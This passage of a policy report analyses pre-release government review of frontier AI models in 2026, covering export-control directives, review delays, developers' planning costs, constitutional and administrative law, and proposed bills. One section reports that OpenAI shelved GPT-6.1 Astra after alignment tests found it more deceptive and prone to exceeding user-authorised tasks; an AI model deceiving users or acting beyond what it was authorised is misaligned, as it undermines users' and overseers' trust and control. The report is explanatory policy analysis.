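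OpenAI's description to Fortune fell somewhere between the two: it shared names and the government gave feedback. All three descriptions could fit the same events. Suppose OpenAI sent a list of 22 companies, officials had doubts about two, and OpenAI removed them. OpenAI would have shared names and received feedback, and Altman could fairly have called the result approval. The difference between feedback and approval matters only if a company wants to ignore the feedback. OpenAI had good reason to treat feedback as a decision, because two weeks earlier, by the government's account, Anthropic had declined a request to withdraw a model and received a binding order the same day.

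After Axios reported that OpenAI had a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope were entirely up to the companies.

Each party had a reason to describe events as it did. Altman was explaining an unwelcome delay to his own staff, and blaming the government was convenient. OpenAI wanted good relations with officials and had described its participation as voluntary. The White House would have found it hard to admit to approving releases a month after Trump had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement. Still, Altman's account best fits the other evidence, including the low limit on partners, which OpenAI had not wanted, and Lutnick's insistence on tests and approval across the government.

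The White House's position was that officials were not deciding whether to permit the release. Officially, then, there was no decision for them to be late with, and OpenAI could not have asked for a deadline.

### Releases after the summer

Much less is public about government access to the models released in the autumn. Officials had finished the framework by then but had kept its terms secret. No start date, end date or number of days appears to be public for American testing of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

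There are reasons to think the government did have them first. The official who defended American-first testing in September said it applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic's commitments to Lutnick in June covered future models, which would include Fable 5.2. Anthropic had also promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and promised that its staff would work alongside the testers. It did not specify how many days of early access they would get.

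It is also unclear whether UK AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The institute published test results on both Astra models on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Testers often publish after a launch even when they had the model before it, so the date doesn't show whether the institute was able to warn OpenAI in time.

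A launch without a public dispute is also weak evidence of a quick review. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the path in the June order. A developer may therefore wait until officials are satisfied before announcing a date, and its customers would see a normal launch whether the review had taken a week or two months. The new process may work smoothly, and both sides may have learned from June, but outsiders can't tell unless the review dates are published.

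### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back itself

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved it (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

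The company made this decision itself, and customers found it no easier to predict than the government's decision. Anyone who had planned around an October launch learned only days before October that it would not happen. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after the news.

OpenAI was in a much better position than Anthropic had been in June. It ran the tests and knew the standard, so it could see the problem developing and estimate how long a better model would take. A named executive also gave the public a reason, whereas the public learned the text of Lutnick's June letter from journalists. But OpenAI also set the standard and could have lowered it. Nobody outside the company could enforce the delay or check whether the successor met the standard when it came out.

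A fixed window would not have led to an October release either. It can limit how long a reviewer delays a model that the developer wants to release, but it can't make a developer release a model that has failed the developer's own tests.

The table counts the days from the start of each restriction until the customers concerned could use the model.

| Model | Trigger | Announced length | Actual length | Published reasons | Outcome |
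|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Department directive, three days after release | "Until further notice" | 19 days | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Returned worldwide with a stricter classifier |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same directive, during the partner stage | "Until further notice" | 14 days until the government allowed access for listed US organisations, longer for others | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Partial return on 26 June, controls lifted on 30 June |
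| GPT-5.6 | White House request before release | "In the coming weeks" | 13 days | The government's request, greater capability and the limits of testing, according to OpenAI | General release on 9 July with changes |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Probably the US policy of testing new frontier models first | None known | Not known | None known | General release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own alignment tests | None known | No release; a later model came out after about seven weeks | Results below the company's standards | Shelved |

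## What does an unpredictable release date cost a developer?

OpenAI waited 13 days to release GPT-5.6 to the public, and Anthropic's customers went without Fable 5 for 19 days. Neither wait was very long, but neither company knew at the start how long it would last. Supporters of a fixed window argue that this uncertainty itself harms developers.

The argument against an unpredictable release date is that a developer commits computing capacity, contracts and staff well before a launch, and its new model will be ahead of rivals only briefly. If the developer doesn't know when a review will end, it has to commit too early or too late, and both mistakes cost money. Officials who can choose the date can also use it to favour one company over another, or to get something in return. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

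### What developers commit before a launch

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for selling shares to the public shows that it has agreed to buy at least $475 billion of computing from cloud providers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). It will owe much of that even if its customers use little computing. Leased chips could bring the total to $750 billion.

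In June, Anthropic's customers had signed up for about $10.8 billion of future services, roughly 2% of what Anthropic had promised its cloud providers. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice.

Anthropic has large fixed costs, and its revenue depends on how attractive its models are. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.28 billion, or about $90 million a day. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, each day of delay would cost about $9 million in sales.

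However, these commitments cover the whole company, and Anthropic can use the computers reserved for a late model for research instead. It spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in those six months, four times the $2.4 billion it spent to serve customers. A company that always wants more computing for research may waste very little when a launch slips by two weeks, although sales staff and advertising are harder to redirect.

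### How long a lead lasts

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Eighty days later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. If 80 days is a typical lead, a 13-day delay uses up about a sixth of it and a 45-day delay more than half. But this is a single test, and OpenAI was reporting on its own model. Roytburg and Nolan noted that Sol still seemed slightly behind Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.

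Falling behind competitors can affect sales within months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which he considered poor by the company's standards. He blamed users' dislike of several Opus models and the strong impression made by OpenAI's Astra. The June suspension probably explains little of the weak growth, since Fable 5 came back on the first day of the quarter. But Anthropic still grew 45% in the quarter after losing its flagship for 19 days.

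If every developer has to wait 30 days before release, the gaps between their releases stay the same. A developer loses ground only when it waits longer than a rival, for example because the rival is a foreign company that doesn't have to wait at all.

### Planning without an end date

Not knowing how long a delay will last adds a cost beyond that of the delay itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reviewer will clear a model on day 10, day 30 or day 50, with equal probability. The developer must choose in advance when its servers, staff and advertising will be ready. It spends $1 million on idle capacity for each day it is ready before clearance, and loses $2 million in sales for each day after clearance that it is not ready.

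| Developer is ready on | Cost if cleared on day 10 | Cost if cleared on day 30 | Cost if cleared on day 50 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | $0 | $20m | $40m | $20m |
| Day 30 | $40m | $0 | $20m | $20m |
| Day 50 | $80m | $40m | $0 | $40m |

Preparing for any date from day 10 to day 30 costs the developer $20 million on average, and no other date costs less. If the developer knew that clearance would come on day 30, it would prepare for that day and pay nothing extra. The average wait is 30 days in both cases, so the whole $20 million comes from not knowing the clearance date.

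The cost would also fall to zero if reviews still varied in length but the reviewer named the release date at the start. Under a 30-day maximum, the developer could release the model on day 30 even if the reviewer was still working, and the average cost would fall to about $13 million.

OpenAI had no end date for its limited preview of GPT-5.6, but it still announced that Sol would run on fast chips from Cerebras in July. The open-ended review made OpenAI's plans less precise but didn't keep it from committing to a month.

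The developer in the example, though, at least knows the three possible dates. In late July 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described "weeks of uncertainty" about how the process would work, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary. A developer in that position can't work out the odds.

### When a certain wait is worse

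The wait itself also costs the developer money. If each day before launch costs $2 million in lost sales, a known 30-day wait costs $60 million. The uncertain review costs $80 million on average, $60 million for the wait and $20 million for the bad planning. A known 40-day wait would also cost $80 million, so this developer should accept up to ten extra days in return for a known date. A known 45-day wait would cost $90 million, more than the uncertain review.

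Trading an uncertain wait for a fixed 45-day one is even worse for the developer if the uncertain wait is usually short. Suppose four reviews in five end after 14 days and the other takes 60. The developer does best to be ready on day 14. A 14-day review then costs it $28 million in lost sales, while a 60-day review costs it $120 million in lost sales and $46 million in idle capacity. The average cost is about $56 million, compared with $90 million for a fixed 45-day wait. A fixed window would leave the developer better off only if it were shorter than about 28 days.

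A company can therefore support fixed windows in principle and still reasonably oppose most of the lengths a legislature might choose. If OpenAI expected future reviews to take about 13 days, as GPT-5.6's did, it would have little reason to accept a fixed 45-day window.

These calculations probably overstate the cost of waiting, because some customers will buy the model later instead of going elsewhere. They also assume that the developer cares only about the average. If a 60-day wait could bankrupt a company, that company would give up much more for a guaranteed date.

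### Unequal treatment and concessions

In June 2026 officials treated the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, differently. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) described GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 as similar models but noted that only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. He asked whether officials would have issued the same order over a flaw in GPT-5.5, or whether they were inclined to punish Anthropic after its falling-out with the Department of War.

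That dispute was about the military use of Anthropic's models. While the company's technical staff were in Washington arguing for Fable 5, the department wrote that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

This suggests bias but doesn't prove it. Sexton's source for the similarity between the models compares how well they write code, whereas officials were worried about hacking. Anthropic made a more relevant comparison, saying GPT-5.5 could do what the report on Fable 5's weakness had shown, but it was defending its own product. Another possible explanation is that Amazon had brought officials a problem with Fable 5 and perhaps nobody had brought them one with GPT-5.5.

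The events show that officials could have favoured one company without anyone being able to prove it. Roytburg and Nolan reported in June that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained of "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Ball has since become head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), so he now has an interest in the outcome.

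Anthropic made several safety commitments to get the controls lifted. Any safety regulator might reasonably have asked for them. But Anthropic was losing business every day the talks went on, which would have pressured it to accept unreasonable demands as well. If the controls had had a fixed end date, the company could have refused and waited.

Even impartial officials would treat rivals unequally if the length of a review varied by chance. With the waits in the first example, a developer could submit its model 30 days before a rival, wait 50 days while the rival waited 10, and launch 10 days after it. A fixed review length would prevent this, but officials could still favour some developers in other ways, such as when deciding which models need a review.

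### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Third Way ask for

When OpenAI agreed to the limited preview in June, it wrote that it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. Axios reported that chief executive Sam Altman told staff it was "not our preferred long term model".

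In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed that the law should require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once it has enough expertise and staff. CAISI would work to "a defined statutory timeline" and could recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model "without penalty". In July, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer repeated the point about consistency in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), criticising "an undefined federal process" and asking for a "consistent and repeatable approach".

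*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) is a line-by-line commentary on OpenAI's proposal, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan agreed that predictability lets companies plan, but objected to automatic release at the deadline because an overloaded CAISI would run out of time, making the review weakest when the agency is busiest. Khan suggested a time-limited extension instead. This would preserve much of the planning benefit, since a developer facing a 30-day review with one possible 15-day extension would still know that the review would end by day 45.

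Anthropic wants the government to have more power over deployments than OpenAI does. On the day it switched off Fable 5, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days earlier, Anthropic (2026) published a framework with several options for such a process. An agency could seek fines or stop further releases, but only for listed violations, and it would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards. Under one option, the agency would need to go to court, and emergency restrictions would lapse after a set period unless a judge upheld them.

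One of the listed violations is giving an independent evaluator too little time, but Anthropic doesn't say how many days would be enough. Anthropic's plan would make the reasons for a delay predictable but leave its length open. OpenAI's plan would fix the length and remove the government's power to extend it. Both companies published their plans before the directive of 12 June, so neither was simply a reaction to it.

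Third Way wants review to be mandatory and models that fail it kept off the market. Sexton wrote that an approach without "predictability and equal treatment will fail". He also wanted decisions to block or release a model to be "time-bound and reversible", which would limit how long a ban lasts but not how long officials take to impose it. He conceded that some agencies take years to act while developers release models every few months, and that a future White House could abuse the power to block releases. Of the three, only OpenAI asks for a deadline on the review itself, and it doesn't propose a number of days.

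### Why some people give these costs little weight

People who oppose any review can accept most of the argument about planning and still reject a fixed window. In the example, a 30-day delay costs $60 million even when the developer knows about it in advance, and a law requiring the delay would guarantee that loss. The Trump administration once took a similar view. Roytburg and Nolan recount that on its first day in office it rescinded a Biden-era rule requiring developers to send safety test results to the government, calling the rule overly burdensome.

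The events of June weaken this position. No law required a review of Fable 5, and officials used export controls to remove it anyway. Without a review law, developers may face fewer delays, but those delays can come without warning and have no set end.

Other people think a developer's planning costs are trivial compared with the danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies thought their strongest models were too dangerous to release. If they are right, such a model should not have a guaranteed release date.

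An unpredictable review can be worth its cost. If it had a one in 5,000 chance of preventing a $100 billion disaster, its expected benefit would be $20 million, the same as the developer's cost in the example.

But this is an argument for thorough testing, and unpredictable dates help only if they result from it. If testers find something worrying on day 25 and take two more weeks to investigate it, the delay makes the release somewhat safer. If a finished report waits two weeks for an official to act on it, the developer loses the same amount of time with no gain in safety. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay in June was of each kind.

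### Dates that developers move themselves

No law could make release dates fully predictable, because developers often change them. After OpenAI tightened its safety practices over its Astra model in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that the change could put OpenAI and Anthropic on different release schedules as both prepared to sell shares. Some observers, including Albergotti in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (2026), wanted OpenAI to go further. The following month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra altogether.

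A developer's own delays are less risky for it than delays imposed by the government. Because it runs the tests, it can slow hiring or postpone advertising before anyone else knows there is a problem. It can also weigh the cost of waiting, including idle servers, against the risk of launching, whereas officials don't bear that cost.

A fixed window gives a developer notice of the release date from the day it submits a model, though it can't prevent delays before then. If the submission date were public, customers would get the same notice. OpenAI gave customers two days' notice of GPT-5.6. A 30-day window with a public submission date would have given them about a month, unless the model needed major repairs. Developers might dislike this because rivals would also learn of each launch a month in advance.

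### What customers and smaller developers lose

A customer that builds products on a new model must plan its own launch. The payroll company from the earlier example would have to keep its product working on the old model, test it on the new one, and put off its advertising until it knew the release date. During OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, companies competing with the preview partners couldn't know how long they would be at a disadvantage.

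Since June, customers have also had to consider that they might lose access to a model they already use. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. According to Oninvest, Forbes wrote that this kind of regulatory risk "must now be factored into the criteria for selecting an AI provider". If buyers follow that advice, a developer on bad terms with Washington will lose sales even when officials take no action against it.

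Customers can protect themselves more cheaply than developers can, because they can often leave at short notice and keep a second supplier ready. These options help less when a customer has spent months fitting its product to one model.

An uncertain release date hurts smaller developers most. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so a $20 million planning loss would hardly matter to it, but a start-up with $100 million would lose a fifth of its money. The start-up may also have no older model to sell while it waits and no staff to answer officials' questions in Washington.

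A fixed window would let such a company raise enough money in advance to cover the wait, but the company would still have to pay for the wait. Khan warned that mandatory audits and evaluations would act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up building its first frontier model, and said that much depends on who pays for them and which models they cover.

To address this, Anthropic proposes exempting small companies. Its framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Almost every start-up would be exempt from the review, even one that found a way to build a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic accepts that such models may come to need less computing, and suggests lawmakers might later add a threshold based on what models can do.

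## What legal power allows a delay, and must it have a time limit?

A legal limit on how long officials can delay a release would help developers if uncertain waits cost them money. The firmest limit in American law applies to officials who license speech. They must decide within a short, specified time, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. Most other agency delays only have to be reasonable.

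### Requests, orders and statutes

A company can ignore a request without breaking the law. An executive order tells federal agencies what to do, but it can bind a private company only if Congress has already given the president that power. In the June order, the president claims no power to make developers wait. A statute can require a developer to submit a model and an agency to decide by a certain date, and it can let courts enforce both duties. It also lasts longer, because a new president can't revoke it alone, the way Trump revoked Biden's order on AI testing.

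Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that officials would struggle to extend an old statute to AI. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency regulates something of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a federal plan to move electricity generation away from coal. Since a 2024 decision, judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of its own powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has the authority to restrict frontier models in general. NIST, CAISI's parent body, can write standards but can't punish anyone for ignoring them.

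Congress would also have to decide whether to write the number of days into the statute or leave it to an agency. An agency's rule normally goes through a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days and a second review of up to 90 days. If both reviews take the full 90 days, the process lasts seven or eight months, not counting drafting, and changing the number later could take just as long. Congress can waive these steps, and agencies can skip some of them in emergencies or for military matters.

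### The Defense Production Act and emergency powers

In *Kicking the Tires* (May 2026), a month before Trump's order, Ball and Frazier looked for an existing law that would let the president require vetting of new models. They considered the Defense Production Act of 1950 the most serious candidate, but still a poor one.

The act's main powers let the president put defence contracts ahead of other work, pay companies to produce critical materials, and collect information from industry. Biden's 2023 order on AI testing relied on the act, but nobody challenged the order, so no court ruled on it. Ball and Frazier argue that the information power is meant for finding weak points in supply chains through testimony and company records, not for making a company hand over a model for vetting. Mark and Scher add that the act is meant to secure supplies for the government, whereas holding back a model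 restricts supply.

In February 2026, War Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the act to make the company provide its models without limits on military use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). He wanted to compel the company to supply a product, which is much closer to the act's purpose than stopping it from selling one.

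The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict many foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. Ball and Frazier quickly dismissed it, along with the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would probably reject stretching either law that far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more specific, noting that the emergency powers act forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its answers. An existing emergency order on information technology does little to help, since its purpose was to keep risky foreign products out of the United States.

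Ball and Frazier therefore proposed a voluntary test in which developers would give CAISI any model with materially new abilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model threatened critical infrastructure, it would tell CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. CISA's director could then draw on a federal fund to help hospitals, local governments and others find and fix their weaknesses, but only after deciding that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently.

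They thought developers would agree because refusing would look terrible if attacks followed. In their example, a developer releases a powerful hacking model days before an election, and the losing side blames the model for the result.

By UK AISI's estimates, two or three weeks would be enough for a standard round of tests and a report. But this is shorter than the 20 working days evaluators recommend, and it leaves little time for fixing any problems. Defenders would get more money but very little extra time. The proposal has no rule for unfinished tests, although under a voluntary scheme the developer could presumably release the model anyway.

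### Was the June export directive lawful?

Export controls weren't on Ball and Frazier's list. Five weeks after they published it, Lutnick used them against Anthropic.

His directive was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The department has often sent such letters to semiconductor companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

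Lutnick cited two sources of authority, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A regulation under that act lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but it knew of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to cover foreigners from every country.

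The hardest legal question is whether a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things that officials might control: the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, but they don't leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. Controlling them would affect the company's foreign employees and hardly anyone else. Some outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. Those outputs could justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block them.

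The department's record makes the access theory hard to defend. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

The government's best reply probably rests on distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving access to the model might amount to transferring the technology. A Harvard Law Review piece questions this argument because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude machine-readable object code, even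 though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" but "standardless", and wanted Congress to create a defined process. Later analyses based on the letter's text were more doubtful, and their objections look strong, at least for ordinary customers who only exchange text with the model.

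No judge has settled the matter. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington. Legion argued in its complaint, according to War on the Rocks, that no statute the government could plausibly cite gave it the power to issue the directive. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), an item from Legion's lawyers.

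Officials can therefore use the same theory again. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told The Information that export controls could rein in AI developers (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

### The time limit for licensing speech

Under the First Amendment, courts are highly suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require permission before speaking. An official who never answers a request can silence the speaker as effectively as one who refuses it, but without having to give reasons or make a decision that a judge can review.

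In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland scheme that required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors before showing them. The case arose after a Baltimore exhibitor showed a film without submitting it. The Court set out three safeguards for such schemes. Any restraint before a court has ruled must last only for a specified, brief period. A court must be able to review the decision quickly. The censor, not the speaker, must go to court and prove that the restraint is justified.

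*FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990) shows how a deadline can fail. Dallas required adult bookshops and cinemas to get a licence, and its police chief had 30 days to act on an application. But the chief couldn't approve a licence until other city departments had inspected the premises, and those inspections had no deadline. Six of the nine justices agreed that the scheme needed an effective time limit, but they split on whether the city also had to go to court to defend a refusal.

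The closest case on software is *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program and needed an export licence to publish its source code online. The Commerce Department had to decide on his application within 90 days or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Two of the three judges held that referral could make the 90-day limit meaningless, and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional.

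The June order similarly sets no time limit on its partner stage. That would be a serious problem if the order were a compulsory licence for speech, but it is voluntary on paper, so the rule probably doesn't apply to it. The export directive did require a licence, and Lutnick imposed that requirement "until further notice". If a court had treated access to Fable 5 as speech, the government would have had great difficulty defending the lack of a time limit.

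None of these cases sets a specific number of days. A statutory 30-day review that ended in release unless the government went to court would easily satisfy the rule, but a 90-day review would be harder to call brief.

### Is releasing a model speech?

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write them and discuss them with each other. They think it probably doesn't protect a model's weights, because the weights instruct a machine and nobody reads them to learn what the developer thinks.

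They compare weights to object code and write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*. That overstates the case against weights, because the court expressly took no position on object code, which Bernstein's case didn't involve. The court also rejected the government's argument that expression loses its protection once it can make a computer do something.

Developers have a better argument based on a model's outputs, which are words and pictures. The First Amendment protects people's right to receive speech, including foreign propaganda, as well as their right to speak. Users also write their own articles and letters with models, so if the government holds back a model for 60 days, it delays a tool that millions of people would use to speak.

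However, courts have often upheld restrictions on software because of what it does. Mark and Scher cite cases on software that simulates nuclear reactors and on files for making untraceable guns. A review of a model's hacking ability similarly tests whether the model can break into a network, not what opinions it expresses. The Supreme Court has also excused some permit schemes from the *Freedman* procedures when they don't depend on the content of the speech. It did so for a Chicago park permit in 2002, three years after *Bernstein*.

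The comparison with permits works less well for biology, because a tester who checks whether a model explains how to make a pathogen has to judge the content of its answers. Courts review rules about content much more strictly, although national security can sometimes justify them.

How often officials can use the power matters too. The Supreme Court has said that a newspaper can't attack an ordinary building-permit law as censorship merely because it needs a permit for a printing plant, since the law gives officials few chances to punish what the paper prints. A general safety review is a lot like a building permit, but a handful of developers would have to go through it every few months, and their executives often criticise the officials who would run it.

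A court would probably allow a safety review with clear criteria, even if it gave models some protection as speech. It would be less likely to accept a review that lets officials refuse for any reason or wait indefinitely. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that a licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections even though it's unclear whether weights are speech. That seems sensible, because a deadline and a right to go to court are much easier to write into a law at the start than to add after a judge has struck it down.

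The government can sometimes restrain speech without following these procedures if it proves that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the country. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Before anyone has used a particular model, it would be difficult to prove that it would cause harm on that scale.

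### Suing over a delay

A developer that can't rely on a free speech claim would turn to the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. It requires agencies to finish matters "within a reasonable time" and lets courts order action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed".

Courts interpret "a reasonable time" generously. Since a 1984 case about the telecommunications regulator, the federal appeals court in Washington has weighed factors including any timetable Congress set, the harm from waiting, and the agency's other priorities. In 2004 the court wrote that a reasonable time is typically a matter of weeks or months, not years. By that standard, a developer that sued over the 13 days OpenAI waited would almost certainly lose.

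Courts may not enforce even a statutory deadline. In 1991 the same court considered a complaint from Barr Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs, that the Food and Drug Administration had missed a 180-day statutory deadline for deciding on Barr's applications. The judges agreed that the agency was late but refused to order it to act, because that would only have moved Barr ahead of other companies in the queue. If the law automatically let a developer release its model once the deadline passed, the developer wouldn't need a court order.

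Developers have almost no legal remedy for delays under export controls, because the U.S. Code exempts the Commerce Department's export-control functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its sections on judicial review. A developer that receives a letter like Lutnick's can still argue that the letter violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's authority under the export statute, but not simply that the department is taking too long.

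Constitutional claims can move faster, as they did in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. On 27 February 2026 the administration ordered federal agencies and defence contractors to stop dealing with the company. Anthropic sued on 9 March and won a temporary order on 26 March. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that officials had punished the company for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond first.

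That was quick for a lawsuit, but the same pace would have been too slow in June. If Anthropic had taken 10 days to prepare a case against the export directive and the judge 17 days to respond, the order would have come on 9 July, nine days after Lutnick lifted the controls. Anthropic also had unusually good evidence in the earlier case, because Trump and Hegseth had attacked it by name on social media. A developer whose review merely drags on would have no comparable evidence.

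Bernstein's case shows how slow ordinary litigation can be. He had sued by June 1995. A district judge ruled for him in August 1997 but suspended her order two weeks later while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. He won the appeal in May 1999, but that September the appeals court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). After more than four years, he had neither a final ruling nor a precedent that others could rely on.

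A voluntary scheme may leave a developer without grounds to sue. In a 2004 case about public land in Utah, the Supreme Court held that judges can order an agency to take a specific action only if the law requires it. The June order requires no decision at the end of the 30 days, and the White House says developers need no permission to release a model. If OpenAI had sued over its 13 days, the government could have answered that the company was free to launch at any time.

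The developer could argue that the scheme was voluntary in name only. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association proceed with its claim that a New York official had pressured insurers and banks to cut ties with it because of its views. But the developer would have to show that officials coerced it in order to suppress speech, and its only evidence might be a few phone calls. It could instead release the model without waiting, but it might then receive an export-control letter the same day.

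## Which laws and bills set a length?

None of the main laws on frontier models in the United States or the European Union requires developers to wait a set time before release. These laws require developers to publish or file reports, usually by the day of release, but let them choose the release date. China requires registration before launch, but its published deadline covers only part of the process.

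Several proposals in Congress go further. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, would give the National Security Agency at least 21 days with a model before release. A second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, from Warner and fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, would require access at least 45 days before release. An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have given officials up to 90 days for a review. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a report but no waiting period. Outside Congress, OpenAI's framework "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI" calls for a deadline but doesn't propose a number.

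The table sets out the terms of four of these texts.

| Part of the window | 2024 Senate bill | Warner's 21-day bill | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models trigger it | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, and either general-purpose or built for a dangerous field | High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training | The "most capable" models, with no threshold |
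| What starts the clock | The office accepts the developer's notice | A count back from the planned release | No clock before release | Left to Congress |
| Length | Up to 90 days, plus 5 to report the result | At least 21 calendar days | None | A deadline with no number |
| Stopping or extending the clock | No provision | No provision | Not applicable | No provision |
| Default at expiry | No rule | Release | Not applicable | Release "without penalty" |
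| Power to block release | Yes, for weapons and hacking risks | None based on test results | Temporary orders against an imminent catastrophe | None |
| Who learns the result | The developer, with statistics for Congress | The NSA shares guidance | The public sees the developer's own report | The public sees CAISI's findings and the developer's response |

### Twenty-one days and forty-five days

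Warner's July bill comes close to a fixed window. A developer must give an NSA testing centre access to the model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 calendar days before the model enters "interstate or foreign commerce". Nobody can pause the count, and the NSA can't block the release because of what it finds. A developer that hands over a model on 1 March can tell a customer that day that sales will start on 22 March. Under a similar 45-day rule, the date would be 15 April.

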